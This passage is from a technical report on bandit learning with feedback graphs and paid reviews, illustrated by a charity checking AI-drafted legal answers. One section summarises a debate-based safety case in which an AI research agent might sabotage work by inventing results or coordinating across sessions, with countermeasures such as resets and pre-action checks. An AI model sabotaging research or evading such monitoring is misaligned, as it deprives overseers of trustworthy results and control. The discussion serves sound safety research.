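plus a term that grows like √T and remains even when observations are free. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

The exponents come from balancing payments and regret. Suppose the learner buys m observations at a price of c each and spreads them evenly over the K actions. It pays cm in total and sees each action m/K times, so its regret is about T√(K/m). The payment and the regret are equal when m is about K^(1/3)(T/c)^(2/3), and both are then about (cK)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

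This is the same rate as in weakly observable graphs, except that the learner pays for information instead of making bad choices to get it. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) makes the connection explicit. If each observation costs c, a learner that observes each of K actions with probability r pays cKr per round on average, and the regret analysis treats this much like an exploration rate of cKr.

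When losses come from fixed distributions, regret is also higher than in the bandit game, as it is in weakly observable graphs, because a review costs the same however good the output is. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) points out this difference from the bandit game.

The same paper covers cases where the best response depends on the question. If there are d equally common, unrelated topics, the learner plays d separate games of about T/d rounds each. Their total cost is (cKd)^(1/3) T^(2/3), so a charity with eight such topics should expect about twice the cost of a charity with one. No algorithm can improve on this growth by more than logarithmic factors.

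### Sharing reviews among similar responses

A review can also cover a response and its neighbours in the similarity graph, which is an intermediate case between revealing every loss and revealing only one. The bound below doesn't come from any of these papers, but it follows in a few lines from the same inequality for exponential weights. It assumes that the edges are exact, meaning that reviewing one kind reveals the true loss of every similar kind in that round. Edges between real outputs are usually only approximate, which adds an error that the bound doesn't include.

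Let D be a dominating set with γ members. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It draws a kind of response from its weights qₜ and uses it.
2. With probability m/T, it asks for a review. It selects the kind to review uniformly at random from D.
3. It estimates the losses and updates the weights as in Exp3.G, except that Pₜ(i) is now the probability that this round's review reveals the loss of kind i.

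Every kind has an edge from at least one member of D, so Pₜ(i) is at least m/(γT). The second moment of each estimate is therefore at most γT/m. The weights add up to 1 in each round, so the weighted second moments add up to at most γT²/m over the game, and

expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηγT²/(2m).

The best learning rate is η = √(2m ln K/γ)/T, which gives

expected regret ≤ T√(2γ ln K/m).

Here m is the average number of reviews and can be at most T. Unlike in Exp3.G, the learner doesn't have to mix exploration into its choice of responses, because it explores through the reviews.

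As a check, suppose the learner reviews all of D at once, but only with probability m/(γT) in each round. This is label-efficient prediction with m/γ requests, each using γ reviews. Substituting m/γ for m in the label-efficient bound gives the same result. Spreading the reviews out is slightly better, because the learner more often sees kinds that have edges from several members of D.

The dependence on γ matches a lower bound in at least one family of graphs. If the kinds form γ separate groups whose members always have equal losses, the game is the same as paid observations with γ actions, so the lower bound of Seldin and colleagues applies with γ in place of K. In some other graphs, the learner can do better by drawing reviews according to the fractional weights of Chen and colleagues, which replaces γ with the total of those weights.

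### How many reviews to buy

With a price of c per review, the total cost is at most

cm + T√(2γ ln K/m).

The total of the regret bound and the payments is smallest at m = (γ ln K/2)^(1/3) (T/c)^(2/3), where the bound is twice the payments and the total is 3cm. The table gives the results for 1,000 kinds of response, 100,000 rounds and a review cost of 1, which is also the largest loss a response can have in one round.

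| Domination number γ | Best number of reviews | Regret bound | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 | 6,500 | 9,800 |
| 20 | 8,800 | 17,700 | 26,500 |
| 100 | 15,100 | 30,200 | 45,300 |
| 1,000 (no sharing) | 32,600 | 65,100 | 97,700 |

A learner that never pays for a review can lose at most 100,000. Without sharing, 32,600 reviews lower that limit by only about 2%. With γ = 20, the total falls by a factor of 3.7, the cube root of 50.

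Sharing looks more valuable if the target is a fixed level of regret. The bound depends on γ/m, so reducing γ from 1,000 to 20 reduces the number of reviews needed by a factor of 50. Matching the regret bound of 17,700 without sharing would take about 442,000 reviews, or more than four per round.

Even with sharing, a regret bound of 17,700 allows an average excess loss of 0.18 per round, which is a lot for a charity that gives legal advice. The guarantee improves slowly as the number of rounds grows. Over 10 million rounds, the best number of reviews is about 190,000, so the share of rounds reviewed falls from 8.8% to 1.9%, and the total cost per round falls from 0.27 to 0.06.

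If a review costs 10 times as much as the worst loss from a single use, the best number of reviews falls to about 1,900 and the total rises to 57,100. If it costs about 54 times as much, the total reaches 100,000 and the bound no longer justifies any reviews.

These figures are far above the 20 reviews needed to judge a batch of 1,000 outputs with the same similarity graph. In the repeated game, each of the 20 kinds in D receives about 440 reviews because the loss of a kind may change from round to round. If the responses were fixed texts, each always right or always wrong, 20 reviews would again be enough. Many real systems are between these two cases. A prompt produces different answers each time, but its error rate may be fairly stable, and 440 reviews would then estimate that rate to within about five percentage points. The actual regret would probably be well below the bound.

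Pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 at the company that He and colleagues studied, and the shares above imply that those with a human review grew by a factor of about 2.4. The formula suggests that if a similar organisation had the same growth, a fixed set of kinds of output and randomly selected reviews, its regret bound per output would fall by about 35%, because the bound would depend only on the number of reviews. The total harm that the bound allows would still double. The assumption of fixed kinds is doubtful for a company whose programmers keep writing new features, and each new kind of output that resembles none of the others adds 1 to γ.

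### Choosing which outputs to review

So far the learner has had a smallest dominating set to draw from. In a large graph, it would normally have to build a set with the greedy method instead, which at each step adds the output whose review would settle the most uncovered outputs.

It is easy to see why this works fairly well. Suppose R outputs are still uncovered. The γ members of a smallest dominating set cover all of them between them, so at least one member covers R/γ or more. The greedy choice covers at least as many, which leaves at most R(1 − 1/γ). After s choices, at most

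K(1 − 1/γ)^s < K e^(−s/γ)

outputs remain. This is below 1 once s reaches γ ln K, so the greedy set is at most about ln K times larger than necessary. For K = 1,000 and γ = 20, the limit is 139 reviews. A slightly more careful count stops using this argument when about γ outputs are left, since each further choice covers at least one of them. The limit is then about γ(1 + ln(K/γ)), or 98.

The greedy method can in fact need more reviews than the minimum by a logarithmic factor. Suppose a charity needs verdicts on 14 short answers and has five long drafts that it will never send. Reviewing a draft settles every short answer whose claims it contains. Draft A contains the first seven short answers and draft B the other seven, so two reviews are enough. Draft C contains four from each group, D contains two more from each, and E contains the last one from each. The greedy method picks C first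 because it covers eight answers, while A and B cover seven each. It then picks D, which covers four of the remaining six, while A and B cover three each. It needs E to cover the last two, which makes three reviews. With 1,022 short answers and nine drafts built on the same doubling pattern in place of C, D and E, the greedy method uses nine reviews instead of two.

The loss matters less in the repeated game than in a batch. If the greedy set has 98 members instead of 20, a batch costs almost five times as much, but the total cost in the repeated game grows only with the cube root of the set's size, from 26,500 to about 45,000. A linear program can also limit the possible improvement by computing the fractional domination number, which is never larger than γ. If it were 90 for this graph, a better set could save at most eight of the 98 reviews.

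If the budget is too small for a full dominating set, the same greedy method can select a fixed number of outputs, b. By a similar argument, each choice closes at least 1/b of the remaining gap to the best coverage possible with b outputs. After b choices, at most (1 − 1/b)^b of the original gap remains, which is always less than 37%. So if the best ten reviews would settle 600 of 1,000 outputs, the greedy method settles at least 380.

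### When the total matters more than the worst error

Regret adds up the harm from all the rounds, so low regret doesn't rule out a single terrible error. Suppose most of the charity's wrong answers cause a little inconvenience, but the worst could force a family out of its home, a harm 1,000 times the cost of a review. The largest loss is then 1,000 instead of 1, and every regret bound grows in proportion. With γ = 20 and a review in each of the 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 5.3 million. That would allow more than 5,000 errors of the worst kind, so an answer that could have such consequences needs its own review before the charity sends it.

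In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined low-stakes situations, where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage and a bound on total harm is enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses his formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference that any single decision can make, and let k be the number of decisions before developers can retrain the system on what they have learned. The situation is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If the training objective is perfect, the system's total performance can then stay within order ρk√T of that of an aligned system, one that acts as its developers intend.

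For a charity, k might be the number of answers it sends before it can act on the solicitor's verdicts. If it sends 500 answers a week, corrects its system every week and can't lose more than £200 on any one answer, it can lose at most £100,000 a week. If that is too much for the charity, it could lower k by correcting the system more often, and lower ρ by keeping the most sensitive questions away from the AI model.

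The low-stakes assumption also makes changes in the questions less dangerous. After a new housing law, the system may give bad advice for a while, but reviews of the new answers will correct it before the damage becomes large. Small errors can still add up to serious harm if the reviewers don't recognise them as errors.

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use the assumption in a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular purpose. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by inventing results. The developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who is right. Debates continue after deployment, and the developers retrain the agent on the outcomes every k steps.

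Review is not scarce in this scheme. A debate evaluates every answer and action, and a simulated human judge decides it. The difficulty moves from the number of judgments to their quality, because training can't remove errors that the debates fail to catch. If such errors remain in a share e of cases, the regret bound becomes of order

ρk√T + ρeT.

The second term grows in proportion to T. With k = 1 and e = 1%, it exceeds the first term after 10,000 decisions, ignoring constants. A human expert with a consistent blind spot would cause the same kind of regret, and more reviews by the same expert would not reduce it.

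Buhl and colleagues argue that the remaining errors are tolerable by assuming the worst about each one and asking how many bad actions successful sabotage would require. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one session, 0.1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes at least ten bad actions in the same session. If errors occur independently, the probability of ten or more is about one in ten million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 999 sessions and badly throughout the next would have the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose resetting the agent and its data centre after each session and trying to prevent coordination between sessions.

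Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails in high-stakes settings. If a few actions can cause a catastrophe, an error rate above zero is not reassuring, and retraining after a mistake comes too late. Among other things, they suggest applying similar checks to candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They consider this promising but incomplete, and they don't think current techniques support a strong safety case even for low-stakes settings.

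## Similarity that is only approximate

The bound for shared reviews assumes that when an edge connects two outputs, a review of one shows exactly how the other would be judged. With real outputs, the review is more likely to give only an estimate, and it matters a great deal whether the errors in that estimate are random or systematic.

Suppose prompt B has a loss of 0.30 in every round. An exact edge from prompt A to prompt B shows the learner 0.30. A noisy edge shows 0.30 plus a random error that averages zero, perhaps because the solicitor who checks A's answer only skims B's. A biased edge shows a value that is off in the same direction every time, as when the learner takes A's loss of 0.35 as a stand-in for B's. If the noise has a typical size of 0.2, the learner's average for B has these typical errors:

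| Edge from A to B | 1 observation | 100 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| noisy | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| biased | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Noise increases the number of observations a learner needs, but bias limits how accurate the learner can become, however many observations it has. With fewer than 16 observations, the biased edge is still the more accurate of the two.

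### Edges with different amounts of noise

The edges in Mannor and Shamir's original model were already noisy in this sense, with the same error limit for every edge. *Online learning with noisy side observations* (Kocák, Neu and Valko, 2016) lets the noise differ from edge to edge. One of its examples is a solar panel that has to find the best angle to the sun. The panel's sensors also give information about similar angles, but its quality depends on visibility, the sensor and the current angle.

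In their model, every edge has a quality w from 0 to 1. After choosing action i, the learner sees for each action j

w × (loss of j) + (1 − w) × noise,

where w is the quality of the edge from i to j. The noise averages zero, never exceeds a known size R and is independent of everything else. An edge of quality 1 is exact, and an edge of quality 0 shows only noise. Every self-loop has quality 1. The qualities can change from round to round, and the learner finds them out only after it has chosen.

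Suppose j has a loss of 0.6 and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Through an edge of quality 0.5, the learner sees 0.8 or −0.2. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.6 or −0.4, which average 0.6. Through an edge of quality 0.1, the same correction gives 9.6 or −8.4. These also average 0.6, but they lie nine times as far from it. The number of observations needed to average out an error grows with the square of the error's size, so when the edge quality w is small, the learner needs roughly 1/w² observations to get as much information as one exact observation provides.

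A learner could therefore set a threshold s and ignore all edges with a quality below s. Let α(s) be the independence number of the graph that remains. A high threshold keeps only good edges but leaves a large α(s), while a low threshold makes α(s) small but lets in more noise. The effective independence number α* is the best compromise:

α* = the minimum over s of α(s)/s².

For example, suppose 1,000 actions are split into 20 groups of 50, with edges of quality 0.5 within groups and 0.1 between them. With s = 1, only the self-loops remain, so the ratio α(s)/s² is 1,000. With s = 0.5, the edges within groups also remain, so the ratio is 20/0.25 = 80. With s = 0.1, every edge remains, so α(s) is 1 and the ratio is 1/0.01 = 100. The minimum, α*, is therefore 80. Over 100,000 rounds, √(α*T) is about 2,828, compared with 1,414 if the edges within groups were exact and 10,000 for a bandit learner.

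The threshold s = 1 always gives a ratio of at most K, the number of actions, so α* never exceeds K. Noisy edges therefore never make the guarantee much worse than it would be with bandit feedback. If every edge has a quality of at least w, then α* is at most 1/w², however many actions there are.

Choosing a threshold is difficult in practice. Kocák and colleagues' first algorithm, Exp3-IXt, discards the edges below a threshold and achieves regret of order √(α*T), ignoring logarithmic factors, but only with the right threshold. Finding it may require computing up to K² independence numbers, and even one is hard to compute in a large graph.

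Their main algorithm, Exp3-WIX, needs no threshold because it gives noisy observations less influence. It multiplies each observation by the edge's quality, w, and then divides by the average of w² over the actions the learner might have chosen. Like Exp3-IX, it adds a small constant to the denominator, but the following example leaves that constant out.

Suppose an action with a loss of 0.6 has a self-loop and one incoming edge of quality 0.1, and the learner chooses each of the two actions half the time. An estimate that corrects only the average divides every observation by 0.55, which gives 1.09 if the learner chose the action itself and 1.75 or −1.53 if it chose the neighbour. These estimates average to the true loss of 0.6, but their second moment, which controls the regret, is 1.94. Exp3-WIX instead gives 1.19 for the action itself and 0.19 or −0.17 for the neighbour. This keeps the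 average at 0.6 and reduces the second moment to 0.72, the same as if the learner had ignored the neighbour.

The algorithm does as well as the best threshold without knowing it. Its regret bound now depends on the sum over actions i of p(i) divided by the average of w² for action i. For any threshold s, dropping the edges below s and replacing w² by s² on the others can only make the denominators smaller. The sum is therefore at most 1/s² times the sum for the thresholded graph, which is of order α(s) apart from a logarithm. Since this holds for every s, including the best one, the regret is of order (1 + R)√(α*T), again ignoring logarithms. If the graph changes, the average of α* over the rounds replaces α*.

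### How large the effective independence number gets

Kocák and colleagues also computed α* for some artificial graphs. When they drew the qualities at random between 0 and 1, α* grew only logarithmically with the number of actions. With qualities between 0 and 0.5, it grew in proportion to the number of actions at first and levelled off only in larger graphs. This is because a threshold below 1/√K gives a ratio above K, so the edges don't help until the graph has enough of them with qualities above 1/√K.

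Another of their graphs represents sensors on a square grid, where the quality of an edge is 1/(1 + d²) and d is the distance between two sensors. As the grid became finer, α* stayed below about 30, so adding more sensors to the same area eventually made the problem no harder. (On a square with sides of length 1, no quality would be below 1/3 and α* could not exceed 9, so the figure of 30 presumably comes from a different scale.)

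Their simulation had 25 actions on a five-by-five grid, 5,000 rounds and losses that drifted at random. Exp3-WIX did consistently well and had much lower regret than plain Exp3, which ignores observations of the other actions. The versions with a threshold did well only at moderate thresholds, although the best threshold according to the formula for α* was 1. One of these versions treated every edge above the threshold as exact. Its estimates are biased, so it has no guarantee, but it still performed well. This is weak evidence that moderate bias can be harmless in a short game, because the experiment used one sequence of losses and one small graph.

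According to Kocák and colleagues, Wu, György and Szepesvári independently studied an essentially equivalent model in 2015. Their side observations have Gaussian noise whose variance depends on the chosen action. Zero variance corresponds to quality 1 and infinite variance to quality 0. They assumed that the losses also come from fixed Gaussian distributions, and their algorithms require all useful observations to have the same variance. They proved that when every edge, including the self-loops, has the same quality w, the minimax regret is of order √(αT)/w, which equals √(α*T). The effective independence number is therefore the right measure in that case, but as of 2016 nobody had shown whether it is right for every graph.

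### Edges that are wrong in the same direction every time

Bias is harder to deal with because a learner that sees only biased values cannot average it out. Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the T^{3/4} Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs*, encountered it in a pricing problem. A broker offers one price to a seller and another to a buyer, and learns only whether both accepted. If the broker knew how much more likely a trade is at one pair of prices than at another, each attempt would give information about both pairs. But the broker can only estimate this difference, and if the estimate is off by 0.02, every conclusion that relies on it is off by about as much.

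The general model has fixed reward distributions and an undirected graph with a self-loop on every action. For each edge, the learner has a formula that converts an observation of one action into a reading of the other, with an error of at most ε. These are approximate edges in this report's terms. The learner knows ε but not the direction of the error.

The algorithm is UCB-N applied to these readings, with one change. Besides the usual margin, it subtracts a further ε from each average loss, and this ε never shrinks. With high probability, its regret is at most of order

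√(αT) + εT,

ignoring logarithms. The first term is the usual one for exact edges. The second term is linear because even after a very long time, the analysis guarantees only that the chosen action is within about 2ε of the best. A loss of that size in every round adds up in proportion to T.

A game with two actions shows how this can happen. Action A has an average loss of 0.50 and action B has one of 0.46. When the learner chooses A, its reading of B is too high by 0.05, so the losses appear to be 0.50 for A and 0.51 for B. When it chooses B, its reading of A is too low by 0.05, so they appear to be 0.45 for A and 0.46 for B. A therefore looks better by 0.01 on average, however the learner mixes the two actions. The learner stays with A and loses 0.04 more per round than it would with B, which adds up to 400 over 10,000 rounds.

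Subtracting ε doesn't help, because the algorithm subtracts the same amount from both actions and their ranking doesn't change. Using only the direct observations, which show 0.50 for A and 0.46 for B, would help. In any graph with self-loops, a learner can ignore feedback from neighbouring actions and get the bandit rate of √(KT). The linear term is thus a property of this algorithm's bound, and Castiglioni and colleagues don't prove that it applies to every learner.

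Whether the approximate edges are worth using depends on the length of the game. With 1,000 actions, α = 20 and ε = 0.05, the rates are:

| Rounds | With approximate edges | Ignoring the edges |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 950 | 3,200 |
| 100,000 | 6,400 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 54,500 | 31,600 |

The two are equal at about 295,000 rounds. A sensible learner would use neighbouring actions early on to rule out clearly bad ones, then compare the rest directly.

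The learner may also be able to reduce the bias. In the pricing problem, the algorithm first makes a rough estimate for all prices, with precision Δ, and discards the clearly bad ones. It then spends a second phase measuring the differences between the remaining prices to within ε, and only afterwards runs the algorithm for approximate edges. Ignoring logarithms, the total regret is of order

1/Δ³ + Δ/ε³ + √T/Δ + εT.

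A smaller ε lowers the last term but makes the second phase longer. The best choice is Δ = T^(−1/5) and ε = T^(−3/10), which gives regret of order T^(7/10), compared with the best earlier rate of T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, the rate falls from about 31,600 to 15,800.

Bias has a similar effect on shared reviews. The following bound is a derivation from the earlier one and doesn't come from any of these papers. Suppose that each review of a neighbour gives a reading between 0 and 1 whose average is within ε of the true loss. The earlier proof then limits the regret measured in readings. Replacing the readings by true losses changes the learner's total by at most εT and the best action's total by at most εT, so

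expected regret ≤ T√(2γ ln K/m) + 2εT.

In the earlier example with 100,000 rounds, γ = 20 and 8,800 reviews, the first term is about 17,700. An ε of 0.05 adds 10,000, and further reviews of the same 20 kinds would not reduce that 10,000.

### Actions with similar average rewards

In the graphs discussed so far, connected actions need not be similar. Qi, Fei and Zhu (2024), in *Graph Feedback Bandits with Similar Arms*, and Qi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Feedback Bandits on Similar Arms*, assume that two actions have an edge between them exactly when their average rewards differ by less than ε. Their examples include similar songs on a streaming service and medical treatments with similar doses.

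Although ε measures how different the actions may be, choosing one in this model reveals the actual reward of every similar action in that round. This doesn't fit the song example very well, because a service that sees a user save one song can only infer that the user would probably save a similar one. The guarantees therefore leave out the error in that inference. Two prompts that are each wrong 30% of the time have identical averages, but if their mistakes are independent, their verdicts differ in 42% of rounds.

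In this model, similarity limits the graph's independence number. The average rewards of any two actions in an independent set must differ by at least ε, so if the averages range from 0 to 1, the set has at most 1 + 1/ε members. With ε = 0.05, the independence number is at most 21, however many actions there are.

Similarity also rules out hubs like the one in the star graph. Every neighbour of an action lies within ε of it, on one side or the other. Of any three neighbours, at least two lie on the same side, so they are within ε of each other and have an edge between them. An action can therefore reveal at most two members of an independent set. The actions in a dominating set must together reveal every member of the independent set, so α is at most 2γ, and a learner gains little by searching for a small dominating set.

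Regret in this model hardly depends on the graph. An action without an edge to the best one is worse by at least ε, so the learner can rule it out after about ln T/ε² observations. Actions close to the best are the difficult ones, and nearly all of them reveal each other's rewards. Qi and colleagues prove that every learner has regret of at least √T/80 in some game with more than 1/(4ε²) rounds. Mannor and Shamir's larger lower bound of √(αT) doesn't apply, because its proof relies on actions that are almost equally good but have no edge between them.

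Both papers propose two algorithms:

- **Double-UCB** chooses actions it has not yet seen until it has observed every action at least once. The actions it chose form an independent set and serve as representatives. In each later round, it uses an upper-confidence rule to find the most promising representative, and then uses the rule again among that representative's neighbours.
- **Conservative-UCB** selects a representative in the same way, but among the neighbours it chooses the action with the best guaranteed value, which is the average reward minus the margin of error. It can afford this caution because it goes on observing the alternatives without choosing them.

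Double-UCB has regret of order √T ln T, and so does UCB-N on these graphs. The constants are large, with a main term of 16√T ln(√2 T), or about 60,000 over 100,000 rounds. Conservative-UCB can achieve regret of order ln T, but its bound also has the square of the smallest gap between any two near-best actions in the denominator, so it is weak if some of those actions are almost equal.

In the 2025 simulations, which had 10,000 actions and 100,000 rounds, UCB-N had lower regret when the graph connected similar actions than when the same graph connected actions regardless of their rewards. With ε = 0.01, both new algorithms did better than UCB-N. The 2024 paper reports the same ranking with 100,000 actions and a million rounds. All of these experiments used exact observations and a graph based on the true averages, so they don't test what happens when a learner has to judge similarity by some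 other means.

### When new actions keep arriving

The two papers also cover a game where a new action arrives in every round, as new answers do on a question-and-answer website. This resembles a system that keeps producing new outputs. A learner that tries each action once would never finish, but because of similarity, most new actions have a graph edge to an action the learner already knows.

The more cautious algorithm does better here. Double-UCB tries nearly every new action that is similar to the current best. If average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enough of these new actions are worse than the best for its regret to grow in proportion to T. The proven growth is slow, at least 59 per 100,000 rounds with ε = 0.05. Conservative-UCB tries a new action only after it has observed that action enough through its neighbours. Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors,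 for even and for bell-shaped distributions. It helps that the best action seldom changes, only about 12 times in 100,000 rounds if the averages are independent draws from one distribution.

For bell-shaped distributions, the independence number grows slowly as more extreme actions arrive. The 2024 paper estimated this growth as if edges occurred independently, which is wrong for similarity because two actions that are both close to a third are probably close to each other. The 2025 paper instead divides the distance between the highest and lowest averages by ε, which gives an upper bound of order √(ln T)/ε.

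### Choosing how similar is similar enough

Edges are approximate when a learner uses one action's result in place of a similar action's. A wider definition of similarity reduces the independence number but increases the bias. The best balance follows from the bounds above. The rest of this calculation is a derivation that ignores constants and logarithms unless stated otherwise.

Suppose each action is a point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the distance between two actions is the largest difference in any coordinate. Suppose also that the average losses of two actions differ by no more than the distance between them. If we connect every pair of actions within distance ε of each other, each edge has a bias of at most ε.

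We can divide the cube into cells with sides of length ε. Any two actions in the same cell share an edge, so an independent set contains at most one action per cell. There are about ε^(−d) cells, so α is at most of that order. One action from each non-empty cell also forms a dominating set, so the same limit applies to γ. With a radius of 0.1, there are 10 cells in one dimension, 100 in two and 10 billion in ten. Castiglioni and colleagues use the two-dimensional version of this argument for their grid of prices.

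For a learner with approximate edges, regret is then of order

√(ε^(−d) T) + εT.

The two terms are equal at ε = T^(−1/(d+2)), where the regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), or T^(2/3) in one dimension and T^(3/4) in two. According to Castiglioni and colleagues, these match the known rates for Lipschitz bandits, the standard bandit problem with smooth losses.

With m reviews, the bound on the error per round is of order

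√(ε^(−d) ln K/m) + ε,

where this time the ln K stays in. The best radius, and also the order of the error, is

ε = (ln K/m)^(1/(d+2)).

The table shows the result for 10,000 reviews and 1,000 kinds of response, so that ln K is 6.9.

| Dimensions | Best radius and error per round | Cells | Factor in reviews to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 11 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 38 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 181 | 128 |
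| 10 | 0.55 | 431 | 4,096 |

In ten dimensions, the best radius covers more than half the length of the cube in every direction, and the error is still 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. A smaller radius would create so many cells that each would get too few reviews.

The independence number can't exceed the number of actions, which limits how large the error can get. Without sharing, the learner reviews each of the 1,000 kinds separately, and the error is of order √(K ln K/m), or 0.83. Sharing lowers this to 0.55 in ten dimensions and stops helping at around 37 dimensions. If the target error is 0.1, sharing stops helping in far fewer dimensions. Reaching that target takes about 69,000 reviews in two dimensions, but in three dimensions there are 1,000 cells of size 0.1, one for each kind of response, so sharing saves no reviews.

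Castiglioni and colleagues show that structure beyond smoothness can improve these rates. In their pricing problem, a trade never becomes less likely as the two prices become more generous. This ordering lets them beat T^(3/4) in two dimensions. In earlier work on the same problem, they found that the number of samples needed to estimate all the acceptance probabilities to within ε grows like 1/ε³ in any fixed number of dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The correctness of a written answer has no obvious ordering of this kind.

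A learner can also do without a fixed radius. In the spectral bandits that Valko describes, choosing an action reveals only its own reward, and the graph records which actions are likely to have similar rewards. The method measures smoothness by adding up the squared differences in reward across all edges, with more weight on stronger connections. If the first four actions of the five-action graph have average rewards of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the sum is 0.03 with equal weights. If the fourth has a reward of 0.9 instead, the sum rises to 0.27. The learner then fits a smooth function to the rewards it has seen. Its regret depends on an effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe a smooth function on the graph. This can be much smaller than the number of actions. Spectral bandits can be used to recommend films, where there are far more films than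 chances to ask a user about them.

### What the dimension means for text

A common way to measure the similarity of two texts is to compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. These lists often have hundreds of entries or more. If the outputs really varied in hundreds of independent directions, then by the calculation above, they could not share reviews.

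The number of entries in an embedding is only an upper limit on d, however. If five answers to a question about notice periods differ mainly in the period they state and in how formal they sound, they lie close to a two-dimensional surface inside the larger space. d is the rate at which the number of cells grows as the radius shrinks, and anyone with the embeddings can estimate it without an expert. If it takes 20 representatives to cover the outputs at one radius and 80 at half that radius, the outputs behave as if they had two dimensions. If it takes 640 at half the radius, they behave as if they had five. Outputs in tight clusters are easier still, because the number of representatives stops growing once the radius is smaller than the space between clusters.

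Embeddings alone can't confirm the other assumption, that losses vary smoothly. "The landlord must give two months' notice" and "the landlord must give two weeks' notice" differ by one word and may have nearly the same embedding, but at most one of them is right. A single verdict of right or wrong can't vary smoothly, since it jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere. The error rate of a prompt can, and so can the share of false edges at a given distance, but only reviews can measure how quickly that share rises.

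A representation with fewer dimensions reduces the number of reviews only if it keeps the differences that affect the verdict. Removing the direction that separates "months" from "weeks" would lower α and increase the bias. For the charity's question, it may be better to extract the notice period from each answer and compare only that. The answers then lie on a line, and two that state the same period get the same verdict on it, however they are worded.

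## Graphs that are unknown or change, and environments that react

Comparing the stated notice periods gives the charity a simple graph for one question, but the next question may need a different one. Most of the results so far assume that the learner knows the graph and that it never changes. *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (2026) still makes both assumptions.

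If the graph changes from round to round, the regret rate depends heavily on when the learner sees it. The table gives the rates up to logarithmic factors. In the first two rows, α and δ are averages over the rounds. In the third, α is an upper limit for every round.

| The learner sees the graph | Losses | Strongly observable graphs | Weakly observable graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| before each choice | any | √(αT) | δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
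| after each choice | any | √(αT) | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| never | from fixed distributions | √(αT) | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| never | any | √(KT) with all self-loops, otherwise T | T |

### Seeing the graph before or after choosing

Alon and colleagues call a game informed if the learner sees each round's graph before choosing, and uninformed if it sees the graph only afterwards. On strongly observable graphs, the difference doesn't matter, because Exp3.G needs the graph only after the choice. Exp3.G's regret bound sums a term of order α over the rounds, so a game with α = 5 in half the rounds and α = 35 in the other half has the same rate as one where α is always 20.

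Weakly observable graphs are different because the learner has to explore with particular actions. In the informed game, it can find a new dominating set in each round, and the average of δ replaces δ in the bound. In the uninformed game, it has to guess which actions will be informative.

Alon and colleagues show how much this can hurt the learner with the following game. Action 1 has an average loss slightly above or below one half, and the learner has to find out which. Action 2 has an average loss of exactly one half, and all other actions have a loss of 1. In each round, the adversary secretly picks one of these bad actions at random, and only that action reveals the loss of action 1. The learner sees the losses of every action except action 1 whatever it chooses. Both α and δ are 1 in every round.

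An informed learner can choose the revealing action whenever it explores, so its regret is of order T^(2/3). An uninformed learner has to try about K bad actions for each observation of action 1. Detecting a gap of Δ therefore takes about K/Δ² bad choices instead of 1/Δ², and the same balance as before gives regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). For 1,000 actions and a million rounds, the rate rises from 10,000 to 100,000. No uninformed learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, and Exp3.G achieves it, up to logarithmic factors, by exploring all K actions uniformly.

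The graph for paid reviews is weakly observable, so the timing could matter for the charity too. If the charity computes similarity from the texts, it knows the graph before it selects an answer for review. But if the edges depend on which related answers the solicitor discusses in her notes, it learns the graph only after the review.

Even then, the charity may lose little. Suppose 1,000 kinds of response form 20 groups of 50, and the groups change every day. A review of a randomly selected kind covers any given kind with probability 50/1,000, or 1/20. Choosing at random from a dominating set with one member from each group would give the same probability, so the charity loses nothing by not knowing the groups in advance. The worst case occurs only when reviews of a few kinds are very informative and those kinds keep changing.

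### When the learner never sees the graph

A seller who offers a product for £20 and makes a sale knows that the buyer would also have paid £15. But the seller doesn't find out whether the buyer would have paid £25, so can't tell which other prices would also have revealed that the buyer would pay £15. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2016) uses this example to introduce a game where the learner sees the losses its choice reveals but never the rest of the graph.

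Against an adversary, the extra observations can then be no help. Cohen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(KT), the bandit rate, even if every action has a self-loop and the independence number never exceeds a small constant. Their adversary makes one action slightly better than the others and hides this by leaving out edges.

For example, suppose ordinary actions have a loss of 1 half the time and the special action has one 45% of the time. Choosing any other action reveals an ordinary action's loss with probability 0.9, whatever that loss is. The special action's loss is always visible when it is 1, but when it is 0, each other choice reveals it with probability 9/11. A learner that chooses some other action would see the following:

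| What the learner sees | Special action | Ordinary action |
|---|---|---|
| a loss of 1 | 45% | 45% |
| a loss of 0 | 45% | 45% |
| nothing | 10% | 10% |

The two columns are identical, so the learner can recognise the special action only by choosing it, as in the bandit game. If the learner saw the whole graph after each round, it could correct for the missing edges. With many actions, about 90% of choices reveal an ordinary action's loss, so Exp3.G would count each observed loss of 1 as 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and its estimates for that action would average 0.5. Every choice reveals the special action's loss, so Exp3.G would count a loss of 1 there as 1, and its estimates would average 0.45.

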